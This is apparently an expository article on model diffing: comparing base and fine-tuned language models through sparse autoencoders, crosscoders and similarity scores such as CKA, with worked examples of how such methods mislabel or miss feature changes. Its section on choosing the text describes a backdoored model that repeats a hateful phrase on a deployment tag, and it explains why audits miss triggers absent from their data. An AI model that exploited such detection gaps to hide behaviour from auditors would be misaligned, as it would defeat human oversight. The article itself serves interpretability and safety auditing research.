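# Comparing base and fine-tuned models in a shared feature basis

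## Models, activations and learned feature dictionaries

Model diffing is the study of how two related neural networks differ internally. The two are most often a language model before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) defines model diffing as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes. Much model-diffing work describes both models with one set of learned features, so that differences between the models appear as differences in particular features.

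### Fine-tuning

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, and this pre-training produces the base model. Fine-tuning then continues training from the base model's weights on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems and receives a reward when a program confirms the answer. In on-policy distillation, it generates text and learns to match a second model's predictions on that text. A chat model is a base model that has been fine-tuned into an assistant.

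Researchers have reason to expect the change to be limited, because fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than pre-training, which Minder and colleagues point out is where a model acquires its general knowledge and generic circuitry. Consistent with this, Ren (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, matched full fine-tuning under all three kinds of training just described by setting fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero and changing nothing else. This shows that a small change can be enough, but not that ordinary fine-tuning makes only a small change. Deleting even that few weights can also alter what the model computes on every input.

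### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), whose hidden units are the model's neurons. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

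$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is that layer's computation. The running total, called the residual stream, is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because layers pass information to one another only through it.

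An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. For example, Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each activation in its residual stream contains 4,096 numbers. A text of a thousand tokens therefore yields 32,000 of these activations, one per token after each layer.

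The individual coordinates of an activation need not mean anything. Rotating the residual stream, and rotating every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged even though every coordinate changes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe this as the stream having no privileged basis. Describing an activation in meaningful parts therefore requires something other than its coordinates.

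### Directions as concepts

Researchers usually propose that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. Early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", suggesting that one direction represents gender and another royalty. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) add an argument based on how neurons compute. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept in one step if it lies along a fixed direction, but a concept stored in a curved arrangement would take more steps to detect.

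Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state the resulting linear representation hypothesis as a formula. An activation is approximately a weighted sum of directions,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $\rho_j(x)$ measures how strongly property $j$ is present in input $x$ and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. A property or concept that the model represents in this way is a feature, whether or not any method ever finds it.

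The hypothesis has exceptions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features with a clear meaning have a more complicated geometry than a single line. A method that can only output directions will split such a feature across several directions, and the number of directions depends partly on the method.

### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model trained on most of what people write presumably needs to represent more concepts than that. Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly at right angles, since their number can grow exponentially with the dimension. In superposition, a network uses such directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, so reading one feature also picks up a little of others. This interference stays low when features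 are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

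An example from Shi and colleagues shows how this works and where it fails. Three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and features take only non-negative values. If one feature is active with strength $t$, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting negative values to zero recovers the input exactly, so two dimensions can hold three features without loss when only one is active at a time. If all three are active with equal strength, however, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active. No method can tell these two cases apart from the activation alone, so recovering features requires an assumption about which combinations occur.

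Superposition became the leading explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a small language model in which one neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such cases persuaded most of the field to learn features instead of interpreting individual neurons.

In late 2026, Cammarata challenged that consensus in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic examples. He estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and open to concise description. In *Returning to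 the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

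The dispute matters here because neurons are already part of the model, while features must be learned separately. But it concerns the MLP layers, and most comparisons of base and fine-tuned models use activations from the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. The elements are latents. The name keeps them apart from features, since a latent is only an estimate of a feature and may be a poor one. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder first computes an activation strength for every latent:

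$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds when it fires. Each has length one in this version. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and decoder vectors to make the following quantity small on average:

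$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the problem would have no useful solution, because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions can reproduce the same activation in infinitely many ways.

An example with three dimensions and five latents shows the effect of the penalty. The offsets are zero and the activation is $x = (3, 4, 2)$.

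| Latent | Decoder vector | Strength, sparser account | Strength, alternative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |

Five times latent 4 is (3, 4, 0), and adding twice latent 3 gives (3, 4, 2). Latents 1, 2 and 3 can also reconstruct this vector exactly, so reconstruction error alone cannot decide between the two reconstructions. Their total strengths are 7 and 9, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalties are 0.7 and 0.9, and the SAE's objective favours the reconstruction with two latents.

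The encoder has to find this answer in one step. Projecting $x$ onto the decoder vectors would wrongly give 3 for latent 1 and 4 for latent 2, so the encoder has its own weights. For latent 1, the row (1, −0.75, 0) works on this input, since 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0. Bricken and colleagues chose such a simple encoder partly because they worried that a stronger search procedure might recover features that the model itself cannot use.

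The penalty also makes the strengths too small. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the strengths that minimise the objective are 4.95 and 1.95 instead of the correct 5 and 2, because lowering them slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. Later designs avoid this by limiting the number of active latents directly. BatchTopK, for instance, keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, so that a fixed average number are active per token.

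Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were live. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, so it doesn't show how many features the model has. Good evaluation scores are also weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

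### Comparing two models

After a program changes, programmers usually run a "diff" tool, which lists the changed lines, and review only those. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes this as reviewing 50 lines instead of a million. Model diffing is an attempt to do the same for neural networks, mainly so that safety reviewers can focus on what is new since the last trusted version. As far as Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues know, the OpenAI Clarity Team first stated the problem in 2018 (*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, 2024). Chris Olah, a member of that team, presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019.

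Fine-tuned models are the natural application for model comparison. Companies fine-tune nearly every model they deploy, and Lindsey and colleagues add that in many theoretical arguments about dangerous AI, the danger would arise during fine-tuning, especially reinforcement learning. They also hope that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves most of the model unchanged.

The analogy with software breaks down at one point. Program files arrive already divided into lines, and a diff tool only has to match them. Activations arrive as undivided vectors, so researchers must estimate the "lines" before they can compare anything. They have three ways to do so:

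- **Learn a dictionary for each model**, then match the latents of one with those of the other. Randomness in training means that two SAEs can differ even when the models do not.
- **Fix one basis beforehand** and describe both models in it. The basis may be an SAE trained on the base model alone. It may also be the neurons, as in the work of Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, who compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its base version.
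- **Learn one dictionary on both models at once.** The main tool is the crosscoder, an SAE in which each latent has one activation strength and a separate decoder vector for each model. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes crosscoders as the standard instrument of model diffing.

These methods all find differences, often many. Anthropic warns that a single comparison can flag thousands of features as unique to one model, with perhaps only a small fraction pointing to meaningful risks. A more basic problem, found by Minder and colleagues, is that the original crosscoder can label a concept as exclusive to the chat model when both models have it.

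The five-latent dictionary shows how such trouble can arise. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activation for some token from (3, 4, 2) to (4, 4, 2). Latents 3 and 4 keep their strengths, and latent 1 goes from 0 to 1 (ignoring the slight shrinkage), so it appears to be inactive in the base model and active in the fine-tuned one. If we remove latent 4 from the dictionary, both activations still have exact reconstructions, but latent 1 now goes from 3 to 4, so it appears to have been active all along and to have grown by a third. The one-unit shift along the first axis is a fact about the two models, but whether a feature appeared or merely strengthened depends, so far, on the dictionary. When does a difference assigned to a feature reflect the models rather than the method?

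## What can differ between two models, and what activations can settle

To judge whether a reported difference is real, we first need a list of the ways in which two models can differ. Suppose a base model and its fine-tuned version read the same text. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, their activations at one layer for token $t$ are approximately

$$h^{B}(t) \approx b^{B} + \sum_j \rho^{B}_j(t)\, w^{B}_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad h^{F}(t) \approx b^{F} + \sum_j \rho^{F}_j(t)\, w^{F}_j$$

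The superscripts mark the base and fine-tuned models. As before, $\rho_j(t)$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $w_j$ is its direction, here with length one. The offset $b$ is the same for every token. Using one index $j$ for both models assumes that we already know which feature in one corresponds to which in the other, but activations aren't labeled with this correspondence.

Fine-tuning can change this picture in six ways. The examples follow a feature for harmful requests.

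| Change | In the formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A feature appears or disappears | $\rho_j$ is zero on every input in one model | Only the fine-tuned model represents harmful requests |
| Its direction turns | $w_j^F \neq w_j^B$ | Both models represent them, along different directions |
| Its strength scales | $\rho_j^F = c\,\rho_j^B$ | The direction is the same, but the feature is twice as strong |
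| It fires on other inputs | $\rho_j^F$ and $\rho_j^B$ are non-zero on different tokens | The feature now fires on insults too |
| The whole space rotates | $w_j^F = Q\,w_j^B$ for every $j$, with one rotation $Q$ | The feature turns together with all the others |
| Later layers use it differently | Nothing changes at this layer | The same activation now leads to a refusal |

Several of these can happen at once. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) includes an experiment on a small network that had to learn a task built from ten features it already had and one new one. Ordinary full fine-tuning distorted the old features. Two more conservative methods learned the new feature and left the old ones almost intact.

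Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the mix of changes is harder to establish. Minder and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning mostly reweights or strengthens what the base model already has, but they say conclusive evidence remains elusive.

### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, different values of it always lead to different data. When two values lead to the same data, no amount of data can distinguish them, which is a separate problem from having too little text. For example, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can't work out either number, even if they are told the total again.

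The simplest ambiguity is between a feature's strength and the length of its direction. Only their product enters the activation, so doubling every strength and halving the direction's length leaves the activation unchanged. Separating the two requires a convention. If every direction has length one, any change of scale between the models appears in the strengths. A crosscoder uses a single strength for both models, so the same change appears as a longer decoder vector for one of them.

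A turned direction is harder to tell from a new feature, because

$$\rho_j\, w_j^F = \rho_j\, w_j^B + \rho_j\,(w_j^F - w_j^B)$$

The left side describes a feature whose direction has changed, while the right side describes the feature in its original direction plus a new feature that always fires with it. Both descriptions give the same activations. A sparse dictionary favours the first because it needs one active latent instead of two, but that preference is an assumption about how models work that the activations cannot confirm.

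A new feature can also be hard to tell from an old one that now fires on different inputs. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues give the example of a base model with a feature for an assistant refusing a request. The fine-tuned model might have a similar feature that also takes in context from the user's message. One could describe this as one feature whose use has changed, or as one feature lost and another gained. The researchers tested a crosscoder on artificial activations for two models that shared the same pool of features, varying how often each feature fired in both models at once. The crosscoder represented features that rarely fired in both at once as exclusive to one model, although both models had all of them. Minder and colleagues note a significant limitation of their own results, that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a truly new latent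 from an existing one that now fires on different inputs.

A feature that fires on every token with the same strength is invisible to a crosscoder, because it adds the same vector to every activation, as the offset $b$ does. A reader of *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that fine-tuning could make a feature permanently active in this way, and that the crosscoder would then absorb it into its offset.

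Comparing activations at one layer cannot detect changes in how later layers use a feature. A transformer computes its layers in order, so on a fixed text the activations at layer 13 do not depend on the weights of later layers. If fine-tuning altered only those later weights, the two models would have identical activations at layer 13, and a comparison there would correctly find no difference, however much the behaviour had changed.

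Conversely, activations can differ when nothing important has changed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the features they extract reflect differences in how the models process information or only more superficial differences in representation.

### A rotation that leaves behaviour unchanged

A layer with two dimensions might have two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the features have strengths 3 and 1 on a token, the token's activation is (3, 1). If fine-tuning then rotates everything by 30 degrees, the directions become (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), and the activation becomes (2.10, 2.37).

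Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Here each feature's new direction has a cosine of 0.87 with its old one. Anyone who requires a cosine above 0.9 to call two directions the same would report that both features have changed.

Whether the behaviour changes depends on the next layer. Suppose a neuron there reads the first feature with the weights (1, 0), so it received 3 before fine-tuning. If its weights stay the same, it now receives 2.10. If they also rotate, to (0.87, 0.5), it receives 0.87 × 2.10 + 0.5 × 2.37, which is 3 again apart from rounding. The activations at the first layer are the same in both cases.

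This is the freedom that leaves a transformer's residual stream without a privileged basis. Ashkboos and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use it to compress language models. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short derivation. Write a block of the network as $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $Q\,W_{\text{out}}$. On a rotated input, the new block gives

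$$F'(Qx) = Q\,W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,Q^\top Q\,x) = Q\,F(x)$$

since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. The rotation cancels before the nonlinear function and returns after it. The block therefore adds a rotated output to a rotated residual stream, and everything downstream can continue in the same way.

Between blocks, most recent models apply RMSNorm, which rescales an activation according to its length, and rotation does not change length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it treats the direction with equal coordinates differently from the others. But a model with LayerNorm can be rewritten in an equivalent form with RMSNorm. Any rotation or reflection of the residual stream then yields a model with the same function, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025).

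Activations can show whether all features rotated together or individual features changed direction separately. If all features rotate together, the angles between them stay the same, and one rotation matrix $Q$ maps every base activation to its fine-tuned counterpart. If only one feature changes direction, there is generally no such matrix. Activations cannot show whether the later weights also rotated.

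A large common rotation seems unlikely when fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In a crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty, 90% of the shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their base and chat decoder vectors, whereas the rotation in the example would have put all of them at 0.87. In a BatchTopK crosscoder trained on the same layer of the same models, the figure was 61%. The two percentages cover different sets of latents, but the number of directions that seem to have turned clearly depends on the crosscoder as well as the models.

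### Why similar outputs do not settle the question

One might hope to avoid these ambiguities by looking at what the models predict. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show how far this can go. They study the last vector $f(x)$ that a model computes before its prediction. The model also holds a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token $y$, and the probability of $y$ is

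$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

The probabilities depend only on the products $f(x)^\top g(y)$, so multiplying every $f(x)$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $g(y)$ by the inverse of its transpose leaves them unchanged. Nielsen and colleagues restate a known theorem that gives a converse. If two models assign the same probabilities on every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then some invertible matrix turns one model's $f$ into the other's. Identical outputs therefore determine $f$ only up to an invertible linear map, which may stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it.

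Two models can make nearly identical predictions even when no linear map relates their representations. Nielsen and colleagues construct such pairs, with predictions as close as desired. Both models put nearly all the probability on the same token for each input, but they arrange the token vectors $g(y)$ differently. As these vectors grow longer, the probability concentrates further on that token, and the differences among the unlikely tokens almost vanish from the probabilities. Real image classifiers also reached similar accuracy with dissimilar representations.

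A fine-tuned model may therefore represent ordinary text differently from its base model even if the two models' predictions on that text are almost identical. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) also limits its analysis to the final vectors, because existing identifiability results cover only those. These guarantees don't extend to the middle layers, where most model diffing takes place.

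### Two meanings of "the same feature"

So far, we have assumed that feature $j$ in one model is the counterpart of feature $j$ in the other. Any method needs a rule for what makes two features counterparts, and researchers have used two such rules.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, trained a single dictionary on the activations of all layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. Each element is one fixed direction, so a feature is the same in two layers if it has the same direction in both. The inputs that activate it can still differ between layers. For example, one element responds to the word "left" in any sense at the input, but by layer 4 its strongest activations are all on the verb, as in "he left the house". Its activation strength at layer 4 identifies the verb about as well as a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech,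 scoring 96.5% compared with 96.3% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

Lindsey and colleagues explain that a crosscoder instead treats a feature as the same if it fires on the same data points, even if its direction differs. When they applied a crosscoder to all the layers of an 18-layer model, most features' directions were more stable than expected by chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong.

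Both studies compared layers, but comparing two models involves the same choice between matching features by direction and matching them by firing pattern. That choice determines which changes count as new features. If features are matched by direction, a feature whose direction changes enough counts as one feature lost and another gained, while a feature that fires on new inputs is still the same feature. Matching by firing pattern reverses both results.

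Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, using a crosscoder with a million latents. Almost all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in the two models, but for a few thousand, the correlation between the two directions was very low or negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts these latents represent in a new way, but they haven't investigated this in depth.

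In Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs consisting of a base-exclusive and a chat-exclusive latent with nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs fired mostly in different contexts, some of them almost never together. A rule based on direction would have recorded each of these pairs as one feature that the chat model employs elsewhere. (Other pairs overlapped heavily, which suggests one concept that the crosscoder had split into two latents.)

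### Choosing the text

Any method can only find features that fire on the text it receives. If a feature fires on a fraction $r$ of tokens, the expected number of firings in $N$ tokens is $rN$. If firings are independent, the chance of seeing none is about $e^{-rN}$. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained on 100 million tokens, which gives the following counts.

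| How often the feature fires | Expected firings in 100 million tokens | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Once per million tokens | 100 | Practically zero |
| Once per 10 million | 10 | 0.005% |
| Once per 100 million | 1 | 37% |
| Once per billion | 0.1 | 90% |
| Only on a trigger absent from the text | 0 | 100% |

Real firings cluster in a few documents, so the chance of missing a rare feature is higher than the table suggests. Even if the feature appears in the text, the dictionary must also devote a latent to it. Jiralerspong and Bricken treat a latent as dead once it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens in a row. An extra term in the training loss then pushes dead latents to explain whatever the dictionary is reconstructing badly. A latent that fires on average once per 10 million tokens would not fire at all in more than a third of stretches that long, so this rule would often push it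 to represent something else.

The last row of the table matters most for safety. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to repeat a hateful phrase when a deployment tag appeared in its input. Their method isolated latents connected with the tag. However, a latent can respond to the tag only if the tag occurs in the text, and an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot ensure that it does.

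The kind of text also affects how many differences a method reports. Jiralerspong and Bricken used equal parts general text and chatbot conversations, as did Kissane and colleagues. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' comparisons, the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the team wondered whether too many chat transcripts were responsible. When they removed the transcripts, the number of exclusive features fell by about 20%, but it remained nearly equal between the two models.

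The models were the same in both runs, so about a fifth of the reported differences depended on the text. Those differences may still be real, since a chat model may well have features that activate only on conversations. The other four fifths remain unconfirmed, because they may depend on some property of the text that the test didn't vary. Separating the effect of the text from the effect of the model requires varying both.

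### The chat template

Developers fine-tune chat models on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. To compare a chat model with its base model on conversations, researchers must decide how to handle these tokens.

Kissane and colleagues used the plain labels "User" and "Assistant" for both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The official chat template often broke the base model, and using it only for the chat model would have meant that the two models read different tokens. They were unsure whether their choice was principled, because they suspected that some features specific to the chat model fire mostly on the template's special tokens, which their text lacked.

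Results from Minder and colleagues, who kept the template, support that suspicion. They labelled 134 latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder as exclusive to the chat model. Of these, 40% fired mainly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their firings on such tokens. In their L1 crosscoder, they labelled 3,176 of 73,728 latents, or 4.3%, as exclusive to the chat model. In the crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues, which was also trained with an L1 penalty, they gave the same label to 265 of 16,384, or 1.6%. They suggest the missing template and the smaller dictionary as possible reasons for the lower share, but the comparison cannot separate the two.

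The concentration on template tokens may arise because the chat model does much of its distinctive computation there. It may also arise because the base model handles an unfamiliar format badly, in which case the two models would differ on those tokens regardless of what fine-tuning taught the chat model.

An experiment by Minder and colleagues favours the first reading. They fed the base model's activations into the upper layers of the chat model, but used the chat model's own activations at the template tokens. This brought the predictions as close to the real chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the tested latents did, or slightly closer. The template tokens therefore carry information that the chat model uses. But this does not rule out the second reading for any particular latent, because replacing a whole activation also repairs any disruption caused by the unfamiliar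 format.

For Llama 3, Minder and colleagues replaced some of the template tokens with ordinary text, such as a row of hash signs, because those tokens had very different embeddings (initial vectors) in the two models.

### Layer, scale and token alignment

Lindsey et al., Kissane et al. and Minder et al. all compared base and chat models at a middle layer, which in Gemma 2 2B is about halfway through the 26 layers. These comparisons leave out everything the upper half of the model does. This may be a serious omission, because Minder et al. cite several studies in which fine-tuning changed the upper layers most and left the lower ones largely intact.

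Scale matters because a method may confuse a general change in the size of activations with changes in individual features. Minder and colleagues found that activations in the Gemma chat model are longer than in the base model. They score each latent by comparing the lengths of its two decoder vectors:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\,\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\,\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d^{\,\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\,\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

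Scores from 0.4 to 0.6 count as shared, and scores of 0.9 or more as exclusive to the chat model. If fine-tuning only made every activation 25% longer, each feature would score 0.6, the top of the shared range. To reach 0.9, a feature's decoder vector would have to be five times as long in the chat model as in the base model. A modest change of scale can therefore move features to the edge of the shared range or just past it, but does not create exclusive latents by itself.

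Researchers can remove the general difference by rescaling. Jiralerspong and Bricken, who compared models from different developers, scaled both models' activations to the same median length. They also excluded from the training loss any activation more than twice its batch's median length, because a few extreme vectors would otherwise have dominated. Some activations in the Qwen model were up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token of a text. Kissane and colleagues dropped the first token for the same reason.

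However, if fine-tuning strengthens a few features that are active on most tokens, the median length rises, and rescaling makes all the other features appear weaker. There is no simple answer to whether they really weakened, because RMSNorm removes the overall length before a layer reads the activation, so a feature that keeps its strength while others grow reaches the next layer in a weaker form.

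Finally, a comparison has to pair each activation in one model with an activation in the other. This is easy for a base model and its fine-tuned version, which usually divide text into the same tokens. Models from different developers may divide it differently, so that one has the single token "1989" where another has "198" followed by "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure extends the shorter piece until the two match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. It aligned more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts for both pairs of models they studied, and most of the failures were conversations.

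The same procedure skips special tokens because they differ between models. In a comparison of Gemma's base and chat versions, this would discard the tokens on which 40% of the chat-exclusive latents mainly fire.

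## Similarity scores for whole representations

Before learning any dictionary, researchers can use a similarity score to measure, as a single number, how alike the two models' activations are as a whole. This requires running the same text once through each model, with no training and no matching of features between the models. The most widely used score is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Researchers still use it to study fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of why some kinds of fine-tuning cause less forgetting, defines both CKA and a local variant that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models.

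### Linear CKA and CCA

Put the base model's activations at one layer into a matrix $X$, with one row per token and one column per coordinate. Do the same for the fine-tuned model in $Y$, keeping the tokens in the same order, and subtract each column's mean. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other (apart from a constant that cancels). The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

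CKA is also the cosine between two tables of dot products. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot products between every pair of tokens in the base model, and $YY^\top$ contains the same for the fine-tuned model. CKA is high if the same pairs of tokens are similar in both models, even if the two models use different directions to represent them.

Rotation does not change dot products, so CKA stays at exactly 1 after the 30-degree rotation in the earlier example, even though that rotation altered every feature's direction. Uniform scaling also has no effect, so a model whose activations all became 25% longer would still score 1. Stretching one direction more than the others lowers the score.

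Scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are unchanged by a wider range of transformations, namely any invertible linear map of either model's activations, including stretches and shears. CCA finds one direction in each model such that the activations' projections onto the two correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair whose projections are uncorrelated with those of the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares.

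Kornblith and colleagues show how close the two scores are. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the principal components of $X$ and $Y$, each scaled to length one, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be their variances. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}(u_i^\top v_j)^2$$

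where $p$ is the number of components in the smaller set. CCA gives every component equal weight, while CKA weights each by its variance. Two variants lie in between. SVCCA discards the smallest components before applying CCA, and PWCCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the layer's activations.

Because CCA ignores all invertible linear maps, it fails when there are too few examples. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score with this property gives the same result for all activations if the layer has at least as many coordinates as there are examples. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, a comparison on 4,000 tokens would therefore be worthless.

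### A new feature that barely moves the score

Suppose the base model's activations vary along 100 independent directions, one with variance 100 and 99 with variance 1. Fine-tuning leaves all of them alone and adds one new independent direction with variance 1. The squared covariances between the models sum to 100² + 99 = 10,099. Within the fine-tuned model they sum to 10,100. So

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{10{,}099}{\sqrt{10{,}099}\,\sqrt{10{,}100}} = \sqrt{\frac{10{,}099}{10{,}100}} \approx 0.99995$$

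The new direction carries 1/200, or 0.5%, of the fine-tuned model's variance, but CKA falls by only 0.005%. The drop is this small because the formula squares the variances, and the one large direction contributes 10,000 of the 10,100 total of squared variances.

Other changes to the same base model give very different scores. The CCA column averages the squared correlations over the base model's 100 directions.

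| What fine-tuning does | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotates all directions together | 1 | 1 |
| Adds one direction of variance 1 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| Replaces all 99 small directions with new ones | 0.990 | 0.01 |
| Replaces the large direction with a new one of equal variance | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| Makes one small direction ten times as strong | 0.72 | 1 |

CKA is 0.99 for a model that has lost 99 of its 100 directions and 0.01 for one that has kept 99. CCA reverses these two results, but it doesn't detect a direction added during fine-tuning, because all the base model's directions are still present.

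CKA is even less sensitive to rare features, such as one that responds to a rare trigger. If a new feature fires on one token in 10,000, with a strength ten times the standard deviation of a small direction, its variance is about 0.01 times that direction's, and its appearance lowers CKA by about five billionths.

### Tests against behaviour

The original argument for CKA relies largely on a matching test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one in the same position. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best CCA-type score.

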